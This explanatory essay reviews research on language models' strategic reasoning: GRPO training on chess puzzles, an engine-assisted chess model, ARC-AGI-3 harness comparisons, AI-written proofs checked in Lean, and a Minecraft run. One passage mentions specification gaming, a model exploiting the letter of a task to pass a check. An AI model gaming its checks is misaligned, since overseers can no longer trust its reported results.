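Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used GRPO to train three small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position in FEN and listed the legal moves, so the models didn't have to track the game or work out which moves were legal. One version of the training rewarded only the best move, while the other scored every move by a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it.

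Rewarding only the best move failed completely for two of the three models, as one would expect if they seldom found it. Scoring every move generally worked better, and also beat training the models to copy the right answers. But all the models levelled off at 25 to 30 percent of puzzles solved, while a system rated 1800 solves about 66 percent. Training two of the models beforehand to imitate 1,000 of o3's chains of thought didn't raise the limit, and one of the two models got worse.

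Hwang and colleagues blame weak knowledge of chess from pre-training. When they gave the original models a FEN line and one to five moves, none wrote the resulting position correctly. When the models had to pick the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned ones were right 52 to 54 percent of the time, barely above chance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reward can amplify what a model has learned from text but can't supply basic knowledge the model lacks.

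The first of these tests is strict, because one wrong move counter makes a whole FEN line wrong. DeepSeek-R1 almost never wrote a full position correctly from the moves either, yet it found a legal move nearly half the time. The amount of practice may matter more, since the network that scored the moves had learned from 15 billion scored examples and solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles. Small models with little knowledge of chess stalled after a short course of outcome training, but the experiment doesn't show where larger models would stall, or whether these models would still have stalled with far more practice.

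### A language model that reads the board through an engine

A chess model from Princeton suggests how much the missing knowledge matters. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small general language model to a network from the Leela family of engines. That network processes the position, and added layers let the language model use the network's activations while writing. The combined model, Queen, has about 4 billion parameters. It names a move, gives the continuation it expects and explains both in prose.

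Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connecting layers to answer questions about where the pieces stand and what they can do, both on the current board and after up to eight moves. On new positions, the answers about where pieces stood were 99.97 percent correct, even for future boards. Answers about possible moves, captures and checks were 99.0 percent correct for the current board and 96.1 percent for future ones. They then trained the model on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this stage the model was rated 1782 and still recommended some illegal moves.

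Seven rounds of self-improvement followed. In each round, the model proposed three moves for a position and analysed the position after each one. Another language model combined the analyses into one explanation, which the researchers kept only if Stockfish rated its main line above the model's original line. They then trained the model on the explanations they had kept. Its rating rose to 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess's scale. In the same series of games, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no help from an engine's network, reached 2071 and 2201.

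Bhaskar and colleagues removed the engine's network and described the whole board in words instead, to find out what the network contributed. They reported a rating of 514 for this version, compared with 1782 with the network, both measured before the seven rounds.

| Version | Elo | Puzzles with a sound first move (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's network and board questions | 1782 | 73.9 |
| Board in words and board questions | 514 | 9.7 |
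| Engine's network, no board questions | 514 | 1.3 |

The figure of 514 is also a floor rather than a measurement. Another model in the study has the same rating because it lost all 32 of its games, and both reduced versions carry the same mark, so they presumably lost all of theirs. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, so the games can't show how far below 1978 the reduced versions were. The puzzle scores are more informative. They show that a complete description of the board was not enough for this small model, and that the engine's network did not help it unless it was trained to read the activations.

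Queen supports part of Hwang and colleagues' explanation. With a good representation of the board, training a model on the better of its own analyses raised its rating by 915 points. But the model imitates text selected by Stockfish, which is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The engine's network also plays at a nearly superhuman level by itself, so some of the gain may have come from learning to express what that network already contained. Still, Queen doesn't simply repeat the engine's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it chose a different one 54 percent of the time.

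Queen plays chess better than it explains it. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61, though it may be biased towards its own style. Language models are usually criticised for the reverse, that they can explain rules they fail to follow.

### Games with undisclosed rules

Hwang's models and Queen practised a game whose rules never change. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn the rules of new games while playing them, without being told what the controls do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

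The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so comparing the harnesses row by row is fairer. Scores are in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning retained |
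|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |

The model's parameters didn't change, so 36 points at maximum effort depended on what the harness retained. A picture of a game shows where everything is, but not what the player has worked out, such as that a certain tile changes the colour of a key. FEN has a separate field for castling rights for a similar reason. If the harness discards what the model has worked out and the notes don't cover it, the model has to work it out again. Consistent with this, the full test at medium effort cost about $48,000 with notes alone and $19,000 with the reasoning retained.

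Sinha and colleagues' harness also deleted old reasoning, but their reasoning models still kept an accurate running total. The previous answer in that task contained everything the next step required. In an unfamiliar game, a model also needs its theory of the rules, the evidence for that theory and the rest of its plan.

MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining its reasoning and condensing old material instead of cutting it off raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced a sixth as much output. Each comparison changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. Memory also can't explain all of the failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol still failed most of the test with both changes in place.

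OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9 percent for Astra, 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra's harness had two changed settings, which OpenAI says better match real use. Astra's score of 62.7 percent is probably fairer to compare with the older models' scores, and it is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. These notes resemble the persistent, updatable model that Marcus says language models lack. They are even symbolic, though Astra wrote them as text instead of storing them in a separate program.

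The result also challenges a claim Sutton made in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said the field had no examples of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, although he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. He excluded chess programs and theorem provers because people give them the rules. Javed added that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself. Astra had to discover the rules, and its shorthand looks like an abstraction of its own.

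What Astra learned stayed in its working text, however, and its parameters did not change. Sutton wants them to change because the world is far too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. For example, a person in a new job learns the habits of particular clients over months. Astra's scores show that a model with fixed parameters can learn a small game as it plays, which is a much shorter task than learning those habits.

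Astra's abilities also can't be credited to outcome training alone. OpenAI attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. The newsletter Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped". In a looped network, activations pass through some of the same layers more than once, which adds computation before each token. If that description is right, the architecture changed in a way directly relevant to state tracking.

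### Proofs and experiments

Mathematics suits outcome training unusually well because a program can check a finished proof. The strongest result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A wave that comes to a focus may concentrate very sharply for an instant, but according to the conjecture, it is much less concentrated at a typical moment. As 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, mathematicians had proved it only in two dimensions, in 2019. An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, using a newly constructed differential equation. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the next day.

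The Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, two other famous problems, follow from the result in all dimensions. In the same announcement, OpenAI published a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard logic puzzles are to solve. Hundreds of papers rely on that assumption. In December a model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean proof covers one counterexample, and the accompanying papers extend the result to infinitely many.

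These proofs refute the idea that a system that writes one token at a time can only recombine what people have written. They are also hard to reconcile with LeCun's prediction that long answers are bound to go wrong, since one invalid step would make Lean reject a proof. LeCun's formula does not account for a model's ability to try again after a rejection.

Not all of the recent results needed specialised systems. OpenAI says its earlier solution to a well-known problem in discrete geometry came from a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training or search program for mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens.

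Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics. He told Patel that finding a proof is more like planning, because the model has a goal and the rules are known, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". On this view, a proof of local smoothing, however impressive, doesn't show that the same training will work where nobody knows the rules.

AI research is a useful comparison because experiments test its ideas. MINT Research describes an evaluation by CRUX, a Princeton project, in which papers written by AI agents were rejected. CRUX concluded that the agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research. A second model in a different harness failed in the same ways.

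The contrast with mathematics fits Sutton's distinction, but it is weaker than it looks. An outside evaluator reports a model's failures as well as its successes, while a laboratory can try a model on many open problems and announce only the ones the model solves. OpenAI's geometry result came from testing a model on a collection of such problems. Experiments in AI research often produce measurable results too, so the difference may lie in how slow, noisy and expensive the feedback is.

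Other evidence points the opposite way. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, such as the length of the training run, whereas Claude Fable introduced new ideas. Specification gaming, also named in the title, means exploiting the letter of a task, and it is a standing risk when training rewards whatever passes a check. Checks also leave out some qualities. Lean tests whether a proof is valid but not whether anyone can follow it, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

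### 141 hours of Minecraft

Long games give a model feedback from an environment, which a proof checker cannot replace. In September 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI let Astra play Minecraft, a game of exploring, gathering and building, for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any earlier AI system. According to IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra built a partly automatic farm to collect six blaze rods, then killed several endermen for three ender pearls. Players need both items to reach the dragon at the end of the game.

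Astra put its rare items in a chest at its camp, beside the bed where it would return after dying. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed both. Astra then stopped exploring and grew potatoes for hours, although live stream viewers urged it to move on. It wrote itself reminders to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for creepers, and added a note that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane.

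The model's behaviour can be explained without the sadness or defeat that news reports attributed to it. Sutton had told Patel that language models make no changes when something unexpected happens. Astra did change, and the reminder about chests was a sensible lesson from a single event. But it did not return to its goal, and it extended its caution to harmless plants.

The reminders may have been part of the problem. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors made models without a chain of thought more likely to err again, and a record full of warnings might similarly make timid play more likely. Growing food is also a reasonable first step for a player who has lost everything. One run can't separate these explanations. Restarting the game several times from just after the explosion, with and without the reminders, would show how much the reminders contributed.
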